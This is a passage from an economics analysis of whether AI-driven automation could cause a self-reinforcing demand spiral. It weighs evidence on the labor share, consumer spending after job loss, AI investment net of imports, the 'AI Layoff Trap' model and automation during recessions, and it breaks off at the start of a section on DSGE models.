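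Historians disagree about how much real wages rose during the Industrial Revolution. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that output per worker rose 39 percent between 1780 and 1840. Estimates of real wage growth over the same years include 18 percent, using Allen's own price index, and 35 and 46.5 percent from other historians. By the highest estimate, wages grew faster than output per worker. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher wage estimates, and Allen replies that even the most optimistic series contains a pause in wage growth.

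Crafts's more important disagreement with Allen is about the labor share, which Crafts finds rose slightly, from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. Allen compared output with wages adjusted for workers' cost of living, while Crafts adjusted wages for the prices of what Britain produced, which is the right comparison for the labor share. Cotton cloth and other exports were becoming much cheaper, so wages could keep pace with the value of what workers made while buying little more of what they needed. If Crafts is right, the British case is weak evidence that automation cuts the labor share, but workers still waited a long time for better living standards.

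On either account, there was no demand spiral. Output grew faster than a rapidly growing population, which could not have happened if each round of lost spending had been causing another at least as large. Allen's model is not evidence for this, because it assumes that owners invest everything they save, which rules out a shortage of spending. Since output grew despite decades of poor wages and the ruin of a whole trade, neither is a sign of a spiral. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds that average real wages were also flat in Britain and the United States after 1970, while output per worker grew.

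### Whether adoption slows itself

All of these forces take time, so they work better when automation spreads slowly. Citadel Securities (2026) argued in February that AI would spread slowly enough. The firm is a market maker, which earns money by buying and selling securities with investors. Its note is for professional clients and carries a disclaimer that it is not investment research, which is a reason to check the argument. The argument relies on three factors that would slow the spread of AI.

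Flight, its author, first argues that technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. This assumes that AI will spread like personal computers and the internet. Even if it does, adoption slows only near the top of the curve. If AI can eventually do 40 percent of office tasks, adoption will slow as it nears that share, when most of the displacement has already happened. If AI keeps improving, the top of the curve also keeps rising.

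Regulation, unclear liability for mistakes, and the cost of reorganizing a company around AI also slow automation. Firms pay many of these costs only once, so the costs delay automation more than they limit it. They could fall if AI becomes able to do part of the reorganizing.

The last brake, the rising price of computing, is the most directly relevant to a spiral. If many firms tried to automate at once because sales were weak, they would push up the price of computing and weaken the return link from weak sales to automation. But the cost of a task is the price of computing multiplied by the amount the task needs. If the price triples while the amount needed falls to a sixth, the cost halves. Flight also cites about 2,800 planned US data centers and $650 billion of AI investment, which would add to the supply of computing and hold its price down.

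The note's data end in February 2026 and support the brakes only weakly. Daily use of generative AI at work has been stable, which fits slow adoption, but that figure comes from a survey that counts people who use AI. An agent that replaces a whole team could leave the count unchanged or lower it. The note also cites a 65 percent rise since January 2023 in the prices of commodities linked to AI, which suggests that some inputs are scarce. It gives no figures for the price of computing or the cost of completing a task, so the computing brake remains a plausible assumption.

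Flight also overstates how much automation it would take to cause a lasting fall in demand. He writes that it would require, among other things, near-total replacement of labor, but in Banerjee and Wang's model, a region can settle at permanently lower sales after automation removes only half the cost of each team.

### What an ordinary adjustment predicts

If the economy is going through an ordinary adjustment, an observer should expect the following:

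1. The labor share falls early on, while machines take over tasks faster than new ones appear. It then levels off, and it recovers only if enough new tasks arrive.
2. Workers' consumption dips, because wages stop at once while lower prices and new jobs take time. A demand spiral would begin in the same way.
3. Automated goods become cheaper compared with other goods, or profits rise and firms invest them. If prices hold steady, profits rise and investment does not, these two forces are not working.
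4. Employers hire for other work, including tasks that did not exist before, though often not the people who lost their jobs.
5. Firms automate when machines become cheaper or more capable. Among similar firms with access to the same technology, those with falling sales automate little or no faster than the rest.
6. Each further loss of spending is smaller than the one before, unless new automation adds to it, and total spending then returns to what the economy can produce. Real wages may take decades to catch up.

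## Whether moving income from workers to owners lowers total spending

When automation takes wages from workers, the money goes to owners, software suppliers or, through lower prices, customers. If they spend as much of it as the workers did, total spending stays the same. The shift therefore lowers total spending only if workers cut their spending sharply when they lose wages and owners spend clearly less of an extra dollar than workers do.

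### Spending after a job loss

There is good evidence that workers spend less after losing their jobs. In *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, Ganong and Noel (2019) used bank records to follow 182,000 US households that received unemployment benefits between 2014 and 2016. Spending on nondurables, such as groceries and medicines, fell by 6 percent when the job ended and by less than 1 percent a month while benefits lasted. When benefits ran out, usually after six months, it fell by another 12 percent, more than in all the previous months combined. Altogether, these households cut this spending by roughly a fifth.

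Recipients knew when their unemployment benefits would end and could have saved for it, but many did not. In Florida, where benefits were lower and lasted four months, spending fell further at the start and dropped again when the benefits ended. Households were evidently reacting to the loss of income, not just to the news that they had lost a job.

A wave of layoffs would therefore reduce consumer spending in two steps, with the larger drop coming about six months later. But the study covers a fairly normal job market, in which many people could expect to find similar work. A programmer who thinks the whole occupation is disappearing might cut spending sooner and by more.

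### How much less owners spend

Owners' spending out of profits is harder to measure, because most research sorts households by income or wealth, not by whether their money comes from wages or profits. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending* (Beach, Gamber and Moran, 2025) estimates from US data for 1964 to 2011 that households spend about 65 cents of an extra dollar of income other than government transfers, but that figure combines wages and profits. For wealth, it estimates that the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar, and all other households spend 7.5 cents.

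The gap may be smaller for income. *Estimating the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study, considers what would happen if the bottom 99 percent of households earned some of the income that goes to the wealthiest 1 percent. A simple estimate is that consumption would rise by about $440 billion a year, or 5 percent, but the study's estimate is $230 billion. On this evidence, moving income toward richer households does lower spending, but by about half as much as a simple comparison of rich and poor would suggest.

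Savings that people can use at short notice seem to explain much of the difference in MPC between households. *Consumption Heterogeneity* (2023) uses Danish administrative records to show that the MPC falls strongly as these savings rise, and that they predict it well regardless of a household's other characteristics.

In recessions, the workers who lose the most income tend to be those who spend most of what they earn. *The Matching Multiplier and the Amplification of Recessions* (Patterson, 2023) uses US administrative data to compare actual recessions with a case in which everyone's earnings are equally sensitive to the downturn. The actual pattern raises the economy's overall marginal propensity to consume (MPC) by 20 percent. If the MPC would otherwise have been 0.5, it becomes 0.6, and the simple multiplier rises from 2 to 2.5. This result is for ordinary recessions, however, and AI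 may take income from different people.

### A three-point fall in the labor share

The effect on total spending depends heavily on the gap between the shares of income that workers and owners spend. Suppose an economy produces 100. Workers receive 60 and spend all of it. Owners receive 40 and spend 35 percent of it, or 14, using the middle of the 30 to 40 percent range that Chen reports from other research. Consumption is 74. The remaining 26 is investment, government purchases and other spending, which stays fixed in this example.

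Automation now reduces the labor share to 57 percent. At an output of 100, workers would spend 3 less and owners 1.05 more, so total spending would fall short by 1.95. Firms cut production, incomes fall, and people spend less again. At the new shares people spend 72 cents of each dollar of income, so the loop gain is 0.72. Because this is below 1, the fall stops. Output settles at about 93, where it equals 26 plus 72 percent of itself. Keeping output at 100 would take an extra 1.95 of spending every year for as long as the labor share stayed at 57 percent.

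| Owners spend, per extra dollar | Extra spending needed | Loop gain | Output in the example | Output if the multiplier is 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 3.00 | 0.57 | 93.0 | 94.9 |
| 20 cents | 2.40 | 0.66 | 93.0 | 95.9 |
| 35 cents | 1.95 | 0.72 | 93.0 | 96.7 |
| 60 cents | 1.20 | 0.83 | 93.0 | 98.0 |
| 80 cents | 0.60 | 0.91 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

The fourth column is the same in every row because two effects cancel exactly. Owners who spend more make the first loss smaller, but they also pass on more of each later loss. In each row, other spending is set so that output starts at 100. Workers save nothing, so owners' saving must equal other spending. Since that spending doesn't change, profits can't change either. Owners end up with 43 percent of 93, which is 40, the same as before. Each firm automated to raise its profits, but their combined profits did not rise.

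This result assumes that money leaves the chain only through owners' saving. In a real economy some of it also goes to taxes and imports, so the multiplier is smaller. The last column uses 1.7, the lower limit that Chodorow-Reich's review gives for the United States. With that multiplier, owners' spending makes a large difference. Output falls by 5 percent if they spend nothing and by 1 percent if they spend 80 cents of each dollar.

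Even with a smaller multiplier, the example is a simplification. According to NBER's *Understanding the Macroeconomic Implications of Heterogeneity*, Milton Friedman and Franco Modigliani pointed out important limits to the MPC in the 1950s and 1960s. The main limit here is that people spread their spending over time, so an owner may spend next year the money that the example treats as lost.

### Wage-led and profit-led economies

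The example also assumes that higher profits leave investment and exports unchanged. Economists, mostly in the Keynesian tradition, have long debated whether that is true. They call demand wage-led if moving income toward wages raises total spending, and profit-led if the same shift lowers spending. The effect on consumption alone would make demand wage-led, but lower labor costs can also encourage firms to invest and help them sell abroad. If these effects are strong enough, demand is profit-led.

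For the United States, the answer has tended to depend on the method. According to Rolim (2021), in *A note on 'Wage-led versus profit-led demand regimes'*, "structural" studies, which estimate consumption, investment and trade separately and add up the results, tend to find that demand is wage-led. "Aggregative" studies, which look directly at how output and the labor share move together, tend to find that it is profit-led.

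Blecker (2016), in *Wage-led versus profit-led demand regimes*, argues that much of this disagreement is about time horizons. Most profit-led findings come from methods that emphasize short-run fluctuations. Blecker thinks lower labor costs help investment and exports more in the short run, so demand is more likely to be profit-led at first and wage-led over a longer period.

The short-run findings may reverse cause and effect. When sales drop suddenly, firms usually keep some staff they don't need, so the labor share rises while output falls. An economist could take this as evidence that high wages hurt demand, although the fall in demand came first. *Wage-led versus profit-led demand* (2015) argues that many results may also be biased because they leave out financial variables. For example, if share prices rise sharply while the labor share falls, a study that ignores share prices may attribute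 extra spending to lower wages when it came from richer shareholders.

The long-run evidence for the spending link is therefore stronger than the short-run evidence against it, though neither is conclusive. If Blecker is right about the timing, spending could stay strong for some time while the labor share falls, before the loss appears, so one year of strong spending should give a finance ministry little reassurance.

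### Whether AI investment fills the gap

Investment in AI is the obvious candidate for the extra 1.95. The $650 billion that Citadel Securities cited is 2 percent of US GDP, which at face value is almost exactly what the example requires. But much of the money buys equipment made abroad, which creates income for workers and owners in other countries.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) used national accounts for the first three quarters of 2025. They found that imports of computers and parts were worth more than half of all investment in information processing equipment. Technology investment seemed to add more than 1 percentage point to US growth in the first quarter, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imports. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. Official statistics may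 understate the domestic contribution because they can misclassify servers and miss some of the profits that US chip designers earn on production abroad.

Federal Reserve economists made a similar calculation for the first quarter of 2026. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) added investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. They found a contribution to growth of 0.73 percentage point after imports took away 0.45, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). About 60 cents of each extra dollar therefore went to production in the United States. The economist Menzie Chinn is more pessimistic. In Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), he compared investment in information equipment and software with imports of computers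 and semiconductors and found that they roughly cancelled out except in the second quarter of 2026.

If 60 cents of each dollar invested is spent domestically, investment of 2 percent of GDP adds about 1.2 percent of GDP to domestic spending, three-fifths of the amount needed in the example. That would be enough only if owners spent at least 60 cents of each extra dollar of profit. On Chinn's figures, the investment would add almost nothing. The comparison slightly understates how much of the loss investment would offset, because displaced workers buy imports too, so American producers would lose somewhat less than 1.95 percent of GDP.

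A more serious problem is that only additional investment can make up for lost consumption. Large technology companies were already spending $245 billion in 2024, by Carpinelli and colleagues' count. The rise from there to $650 billion is worth about 1.2 percent of GDP, or about 0.75 percent counting 60 cents of each dollar. That would offset a fall of little more than one percentage point in the labor share. The $650 billion also includes some spending abroad and some unrelated to AI.

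Morgan Stanley later forecast that the five biggest spenders would invest over $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion, or 3.3 percent of GDP, in 2027, according to a column by Greg Ip excerpted in The Dangerous Economist's *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* (2026). That much investment could make up for a fall of two or three points in the labor share, but only while companies kept it up. Servers become obsolete quickly, and replacing them should keep spending high if the data centers earn enough to pay for it.

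### "Ghost GDP" and the accounting reply

Chen turned Citrini Research's "Ghost GDP" into a formula, the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of total wages. If output grows by 3 percent and wages by 1 percent, Ghost GDP is 2 percent. Defined this way, it only measures how fast the labor share is falling, so it can be positive even if owners spend everything they receive.

Flight replied for Citadel Securities that the story breaks the rules of accounting. If output rises, at least one kind of spending must rise too, so output cannot grow while total spending collapses. This is correct, but it rules out very little beyond the crudest version of Ghost GDP, in which the economy produces more and more that nobody buys.

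Consumption can fall while investment rises. Suppose that in the example the labor share falls to 57 percent and other spending rises from 26 to 28.5 because companies build more data centers. Output settles 2 percent higher, at 102, but consumption falls from 74 to 73.5, so shops and restaurants sell less than before. If the return link exists, it would affect these businesses.

Output can also stay far below what the economy could produce. If automation raised potential output to 110 while weak spending held actual output at 93, output and spending would both be 93, and the identity would hold. It would hold even in the first weeks, when firms were making goods they couldn't sell, because statisticians count unsold goods as investment in inventories. Firms would then cut production until inventories stopped growing.

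Flight gives a better argument in the same note. A lasting contraction requires labor income to fall without a compensating rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand. This is a testable claim about how people and governments behave. The example meets Flight's condition by assumption, since it holds other spending fixed. Checking whether the real economy meets it requires figures like the ones above for AI investment.

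### High earners

AI may threaten the wages of people who do much of the country's spending. Chen says the top fifth of earners account for 47 to 65 percent of consumer spending, and argues that they are also the most likely to have work that AI can do. RSM, a consulting firm, cites an estimate as low as 36 percent. Citrini Research's scenario also relies on high earners doing much of the spending.

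The strength of the spending link depends on how much people cut their spending for each dollar they lose, so a large share of total spending does not by itself make the link stronger. In Citrini Research's memo, a product manager's pay falls from $180,000 to $45,000. If she cuts her spending by only half of what she loses, she spends $67,500 less, which is more than a person earning $45,000 could cut by spending nothing. Each layoff among high earners therefore reduces spending more, but each dollar of lost wages probably reduces it less. If the people who lose wages in the example would have spent 70 cents of each dollar instead of all of it, the gap shrinks from 1.95 to 1.05.

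Patterson's matching multiplier could then work in reverse, because the losses would fall on people who can absorb them. But high earners with big mortgages and little cash may have to cut spending as quickly as anyone else, as the Danish evidence on savings suggests. Unemployment benefits are also capped, so they replace a much smaller part of a high salary, and in Florida lower benefits meant an earlier fall in spending.

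### Share prices

Owners can also spend more when their shares rise in value, even without extra income. In *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, Bigot and Espic (2026) of the Banque de France estimated how US consumption responded to income, wealth, credit and unemployment between 1990 and 2019, then applied the results to 2025. They attribute about half of that year's 2.1 percent consumption growth to rising household wealth. The S&P 500 had risen by about 80 percent in three years.

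Their estimate is probably on the high side. According to Chinn, as reported in EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026), it implies that households spend 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of share wealth. Beach and colleagues get 2.7 cents for all wealth since 2012, but only a little over 1 cent for shares, because rich households own most of them. At 1 cent, the wealth effect would explain closer to a fifth of consumption growth in 2025 than a half. Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 4 cents.

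These few cents matter because share prices reflect many years of future profits. If investors value a lasting extra dollar of annual profit at $20, owners who spend 1.2 cents per dollar of wealth would spend about 24 cents more a year. At 2.7 cents they would spend 54 cents more, and at 4 cents they would spend 80 cents more. This range covers most of the table, from a gap that AI investment could fill only with difficulty to one it could fill easily.

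This support lasts only as long as investors stay confident. Chinn calculates that if real household wealth merely stayed flat in 2026, consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower and GDP growth about two-thirds of a point lower. He thought a fall of about 7 percent in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to keep wealth flat. Workers' spending could therefore weaken for years without being noticed while the market rises. If the market fell, consumption could drop in a way that looks like the start of a demand spiral, even if automation had not reduced anyone's wage income.

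### Owners who have enough

So far owners have spent the same share of each extra dollar however rich they become, unlike the owners on Imas's island, who already have all they want. Imas also borrows an example from the economist Luis Garicano. Lighting a home cost a day's wage in 1800, and by the 1990s the real price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000. People did not buy 40,000 times as much light, because at some point every room was bright enough.

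If this happened to most goods at once, lower prices would do little to replace workers' lost spending. With the spending rates in Imas's numerical example, cheaper goods would have to raise basic spending by about 5.5 percent to make up for a fall in the labor share from 60 to 57 percent. If the labor share fell to 5 percent, basic spending would have to double. Imas concludes that the labor share would have to fall a great deal before the economy shrank, but this is true only if lower prices raise basic spending substantially. If they don't raise it at all, any fall in the labor share reduces output.

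As Imas points out, though, air conditioning, foreign travel and video games gave rich people new things to buy. Beach and colleagues' estimate for the top fifth of households is also very low but not zero. Owners' spending may be hard to raise, but it has not yet reached a limit.

Unspent profits add to saving, which ordinarily pushes interest rates down until firms borrow the money and invest it. This fails once interest rates can fall no further, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model. Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, had already built a growth model in which weak demand limits the gains from AI. They used it to explain why wages and productivity grew slowly while unemployment was low, a much milder outcome than collapse.

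## Whether weak sales make firms automate faster

A fall in spending after automation becomes a demand spiral only if firms respond to weaker sales by automating more. That automation would have to cut their payrolls by roughly as much as they lose in sales.

Managers might also see the danger coming. They know that workers are customers, so they could stop laying people off before the damage spreads.

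### Why foresight may not stop firms

*The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by Falk and Tsoukalas, explains why managers might keep automating anyway. Its model describes one industry in which *N* firms sell the same product at the same price. People do all the work until AI becomes available. Every firm then chooses, at the same time, what share of its tasks, α, to automate. Each firm knows exactly how much spending its layoffs will remove. The table defines the other symbols. The dollar amounts are illustrative but keep the ratios in the paper's example, where AI costs 30 percent of the wage.

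| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | cost of having a person do a task | $100 |
| c | cost of having AI do it | $30 |
| s | saving per automated task, w − c | $70 |
| λ | share of their income that workers spend in this industry | 0.5 |
| η | share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 0.3 |
| ℓ | spending the industry loses per automated task, λ(1 − η)w | $35 |
| k | cost of fitting AI into the hardest task | $100 |

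Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Fitting AI into the first one costs nothing, and the cost rises steadily to k for the last.

Automating one more task saves the firm s and costs it kα in integration. It also removes ℓ of spending from the industry, but all N firms share that loss equally, so this firm loses only ℓ/N. The firm stops when the saving no longer exceeds its own costs, at

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k.

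If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop at

α = (s − ℓ) / k.

The share of tasks each firm automates exceeds the share that would maximize the firms' combined profit by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where N is the number of firms. With seven firms, each automates 65 percent of its tasks, although they would all earn more at 35 percent. With very many firms, the share rises to 70 percent, twice the joint optimum.

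The next table shows what this does to a firm that starts with 100 tasks and a payroll of $10,000.

| Number of firms | Tasks each automates | Sales each loses | Change in each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $1,225 | +$613 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $1,838 | +$459 |
| 7 | 65% | $2,275 | +$163 |
| Very many | 70% | $2,450 | 0 |

A single firm bears the whole loss of sales, so it automates only up to the joint optimum. With more competition, firms automate more and earn less profit, and in the last row they earn no more than they did before AI arrived. Workers lose far more. In the seven-firm case, their income falls by $4,550 for every $10,000 they used to earn, even after counting new jobs and benefits.

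A firm that foresees all this still gains nothing by holding back. Suppose one of the seven stops at 35 percent while the others go to 65. It loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs and gives up part of its own saving, so it ends up $288 worse off than before AI arrived. It would have been $163 better off if it had matched the others. Its best choice is 65 percent whatever the others do, so a promise to hold back would not last. If four of the seven could bind themselves to a common limit, they would still choose 50 percent.

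The outcome is worse when AI is only slightly cheaper than a person. If AI cost $80 a task and took no effort to integrate, every firm would automate everything to save $20 a task, but each would also lose $35 of sales per task, leaving it $15 a task poorer.

### Too much automation, but no second round

The formula for α does not contain the firm's sales. Suppose customers outside the industry cut their spending by $1,000 per firm. Every firm earns $1,000 less but still automates 65 percent of its tasks. Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income, which raises spending by a fixed amount, also leaves automation unchanged. A tax of $30 on each automated task, however, would bring the seven firms down to 35 percent, because it changes what a firm gains from automating one more task.

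The firms make their choice only once. If they chose again a year later, with lower sales but the same technology and wages, they would pick 65 percent again and lay off nobody else. Output never falls, because each firm always produces the same amount and weaker spending only lowers the price. Falk and Tsoukalas expect layoffs spreading across several industries to create "reinforcing demand spirals", but their model has one industry and one period, so it cannot produce a spiral. It does explain why firms might automate too much even when they can see the consequences.

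In one extension of *The AI Layoff Trap*, weak sales slow automation slightly instead of speeding it up. The extension lets AI produce more per task than a person does. Each firm then automates more in the hope of taking customers from its rivals, although the firms' gains cancel out. Customers are worth less in a smaller market, so weak sales reduce this incentive. If AI produces a fifth more per task, the seven firms automate about 80 percent of their tasks when each has $10,000 in sales, and about 77 percent when each has $8,000.

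Two other extensions test whether ordinary market forces would correct the problem. In the first, layoffs push wages down, which makes people cheaper to keep. At a wage of $60 instead of $100, the seven firms would automate 27 percent of their tasks instead of 65 percent, still well above the 9 percent that would be best for them jointly. Workers' total income would be lower despite the reduced automation. Including the lost wages that new jobs and benefits replace, it would be about $4,870 per firm, compared with $5,450 at the higher wage.

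In the second, owners spend part of their profits in the industry. If they spend 35 cents of each extra dollar there, they put back up to $24.50 of the $35 that each automated task removes. The seven firms still automate 63 percent of their tasks, compared with 65 percent otherwise, because most of what one firm's owners spend goes to its rivals. Owners' spending can therefore raise total sales substantially while doing very little to limit any single firm's automation.

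Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since cheaper production should normally raise profits. That pattern would be evidence of too much automation, but it would not show that weak sales had caused any of it.

Economists do not yet appear to have published a formal reply to *The Layoff Trap*. The closest is *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht's response to the Citrini scenario. It argues, much as Flight did for Citadel Securities, that owners spend or invest the income they gain. This objection also applies to *The Layoff Trap*, whose model leaves out investment, but it challenges only the spending link. Even if investment replaced every dollar of lost sales, each firm would still ignore most of the effect of its own layoffs.

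### When weak sales favor machines

Weak sales can speed up automation only if they change what a firm gains or pays when it automates. Whether they do depends largely on which cost stays the same when customers leave.

Suppose a warehouse can lease a sorting machine for $100,000 a year, and the machine saves $2 in hourly wages per parcel. It pays for itself above 50,000 parcels a year. If a slump cuts volume from 60,000 to 45,000, the warehouse is better off without it. Now suppose a company's support team costs $100,000 a year however many people call, and an AI service would charge $2 a call. The team is cheaper above 50,000 calls a year. If a slump cuts calls from 60,000 to 45,000, the company saves $10,000 a year by switching to AI.

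Banerjee and Wang's regional model contains a return link because it works like the support team. Much office work is similar, since a firm can't easily employ two-thirds of an accountant and AI suppliers often charge by use. The return link could therefore be stronger for AI than it was for industrial robots. However, firms still have to pay to fit AI into their work, and that cost doesn't fall when they have fewer customers. They can also shrink a team without automating it.

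A slump may also make switching to automation cheaper. Reorganizing a department costs less when there is little to do, because it disrupts fewer orders and takes managers away from less work. In the Layoff Trap model, this would mean a lower k. If k fell from $100 to $90, the seven firms would automate 72 percent of their tasks instead of 65 percent. A company that has to lay people off anyway may also find it easier to automate their work than to hire replacements later.

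### What past recessions suggest

Routine jobs, such as bookkeeping and assembly work, follow set procedures that machines can often take over. The share of Americans in these jobs has been falling for decades, but Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that essentially all the job losses in routine occupations happened in downturns. They also attribute the slow return of jobs after recent recessions to these occupations, an explanation that other economists disputed in the 2010s.

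This is what we would expect if weak sales sped up automation. But employment figures alone don't show that a machine took over the work. The figures would look the same if an employer had closed a plant in a recession or moved it abroad.

Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, come closer to a test by comparing job advertisements across US metropolitan areas after the recession of 2007 to 2009. Employers everywhere could buy much the same technology, but some areas had a far deeper downturn. Skill requirements rose more in the harder-hit areas, and the difference lasted at least until the end of 2015. Requirements also rose more in the areas and firms where capital investment rose more. The effect was strongest in routine office jobs. According to the Richmond Fed's *Did the Great Recession increase Skill Requirements?*, the effect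 appears within occupations, so it doesn't merely reflect a change in the mix of jobs advertised.

If firms automated for reasons unrelated to sales, the harder-hit areas should have changed no faster than the rest. These results are the best evidence that weak sales make firms automate faster. An alternative explanation is that employers can be choosier when many people need work. That could explain the higher requirements in 2010, but it is less convincing for the end of 2015, when US unemployment was back to about 5 percent.

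These results give much less information about how strong the link is. An employer who starts asking clerks for computer skills may not have cut its payroll, and wages in routine office jobs rose relative to other jobs, which would have supported some workers' spending. A rise in skill requirements can't be converted into dollars of wages lost per dollar of sales lost. The comparison between areas also leaves out anything that affected the whole country at once, such as a national fall in investment.

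Evidence from other countries gives less support to the idea that weak sales speed up automation. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017) covers 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. Industries with more routine work, or more exposure to robots, did not regain jobs more slowly after recent recessions. If weak sales generally caused firms to replace routine workers permanently, those industries should have lagged. The link may be stronger in the United States, where employers can dismiss people more easily than in many European countries. In that case, it depends on a country's labor market as well as its technology, and the US experience is a poor guide to other countries.

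Rosalsky (2026) raised the question again in October, in *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* for NPR's *Planet Money*, this time about a recession that AI itself might cause. The article described a possible "double whammy for workers", in which a collapse in AI investment would eliminate jobs directly and the recession could then push other companies to automate. This differs from the Citrini scenario because the first loss of spending comes from investors rather than displaced workers.

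An AI bust would probably affect the cost of automation in two opposing ways, and it is hard to say which would be stronger. Existing data centers would have spare capacity, so the price of computing might fall and make automation cheaper. But AI suppliers that had relied on investors to cover their losses might have to raise prices or shut down.

### How a slump can slow automation

Automation usually requires investment, and investment falls sharply in slumps. A firm that expects few customers has less reason to buy equipment, including equipment that replaces people. *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2021) uses a model in which investment moves about three times as much as output, a ratio chosen to match evidence on interest rate changes.

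Their model also shows how weak demand can reverse automation. Some tasks need a machine and some need a person. For tasks that either can do, a firm picks whichever is cheaper, and the cost of a machine depends on the interest rate. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and loses a tenth of its value each year. It costs the firm $15,000 a year at a real interest rate of 5 percent and $18,000 a year at 8 percent. If a part-time clerk would do the same work for $16,000 a year, the firm buys the machine at 5 percent and hires the clerk at 8 percent.

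If spending stays weak for years and the central bank has already cut its interest rate as far as it can, it has two options in the model. It can keep the rate low, so that firms automate as much as possible and some people remain unemployed. Or it can raise the rate, which makes machines more expensive and pushes wages down until firms hire everybody, but results in less automation and lower productivity.

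Fornaro and Wolf suggest that something similar may explain what happened in Britain after the 2008 financial crisis. Employment recovered fairly quickly, while investment, productivity growth and wages stayed weak. This fits de-automation, in which firms go back to using people for work that machines could do, but a damaged banking system could also have held back investment.

In one of their simulations, the central bank raises the real interest rate by one percentage point, then gradually lowers it again. Employment drops at first, as in an ordinary downturn. Later, firms shift some tasks back to people, and employment recovers faster than output. The size of this effect is only illustrative, because the simulation lets the share of automated tasks vary by little more than half a percentage point. *The Dampened Automation Buffer* (Ferlaino, 2026) argues that standard models overstate how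 far firms switch between machines and people after interest rates rise, and therefore exaggerate both the initial fall in employment and the rebound.

In the 2021 model, as in *The AI Layoff Trap*, weak sales affect a firm's choice between a machine and a person only if they change interest rates or wages. Unemployment holds wages down, which favors hiring people, but a central bank usually responds to weak sales by cutting its interest rate, which favors machines. The rate cut could therefore be part of the link from weak sales back to automation. It also raises spending, so it would be odd to call the combination a spiral unless the extra automation reduced spending by more than the cut raised it. The model can't show whether it does, because all its households are identical and moving income from workers to owners has no effect on spending.

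Interest rates probably matter less for a company that rents AI by the task than for one that buys a machine. The firms that build data centers do the borrowing, and higher rates reach their customers only gradually, through the price of AI. Reversing automation also requires people who can still do the work, and a company that dismissed its translators three years ago may find them hard to replace.

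In their 2026 paper on AI, Fornaro and Wolf assume that workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do, and their model produces a lasting slump. Firms in the model already automate as much as technology allows, so weak sales can't make them automate more. Weak sales instead hold back investment. New technology encourages firms to buy more equipment, but the prospect of fewer customers discourages them, and the two effects cancel out exactly when the real interest rate is held constant. The slump lasts because workers' share of income stays lower, so it doesn't depend on weak sales causing more automation.

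### Automation that was coming anyway

Even if weak sales do speed up automation, the extra layoffs may only be ones that would have happened later anyway. Suppose firms plan to automate 2 of every 100 tasks each year, or 10 over five years. A slump in the third year makes them carry out three years' worth of plans at once, as the table shows.

| Year | Tasks automated without the slump | If the slump brings plans forward | If the slump adds 4 tasks for good |
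|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 16 |

In the third year, automation has jumped from 4 tasks to 10 in both kinds of slump, so an economist who measured the loop gain then would get the same high number for both. In the first kind, the extra loss shrinks to the wages for two tasks in the fourth year and to nothing in the fifth, because firms have already automated the tasks they had planned for those years. In the second kind, workers go on losing the wages for four extra tasks every year.

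This makes it hard for automation that firms merely bring forward to sustain a spiral. Each round of weak sales uses up plans for later years, so firms would have to draw on ever later plans to keep the rounds growing. Even so, a layoff that comes two years early costs the worker two years of wages, and many such layoffs at once can turn a mild recession into a bad one. According to Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, Hershbein and Kahn make the related point that when these changes come in bursts, many workers can find their skills outdated at the same time.

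Evidence from past recessions does not clearly show whether recessions only make firms automate earlier or also add to the total amount of automation. Jaimovich and Siu's pattern, a long decline that happens in steps, fits both explanations, and nobody can observe the same decades without recessions to see whether the decline would have been smaller. Hershbein and Kahn's results are more informative. If the hard-hit areas had only made the change early, the other areas should eventually have caught up. They had not done so by the end of 2015, more than six years after the recession ended, so either firms had brought forward more than six years of change or some of the change was additional.

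The comparison with 2008 may also understate how long a burst of AI automation could last. In Fornaro and Wolf's 2021 model, cheaper capital leads to more automation only while firms have a backlog of tasks that machines could already do but people still do. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites an estimate that about 80 percent of US workers have jobs with tasks that large language models could automate. Many of those tasks will cost too much to automate or will turn out to need a person, but the backlog is probably large, and it grows as AI improves.

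A lasting spiral would still need weak sales to make AI itself improve faster, as in the last step of the Citrini circle. This is possible while investors and customers keep spending on AI. In an AI bust they would spend less, and companies would probably make more use of the AI they already had while better AI took longer to arrive.

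## What standard DSGE models can and cannot show

The spending link and the return link operate at the same time as changes in prices, interest rates and investment, so a finance ministry needs a model to work out their combined effect. To give early warning of a demand spiral, a model should pass four tests:

1. It can produce a demand spiral for some plausible set of numbers. Otherwise it will predict recovery whatever happens.
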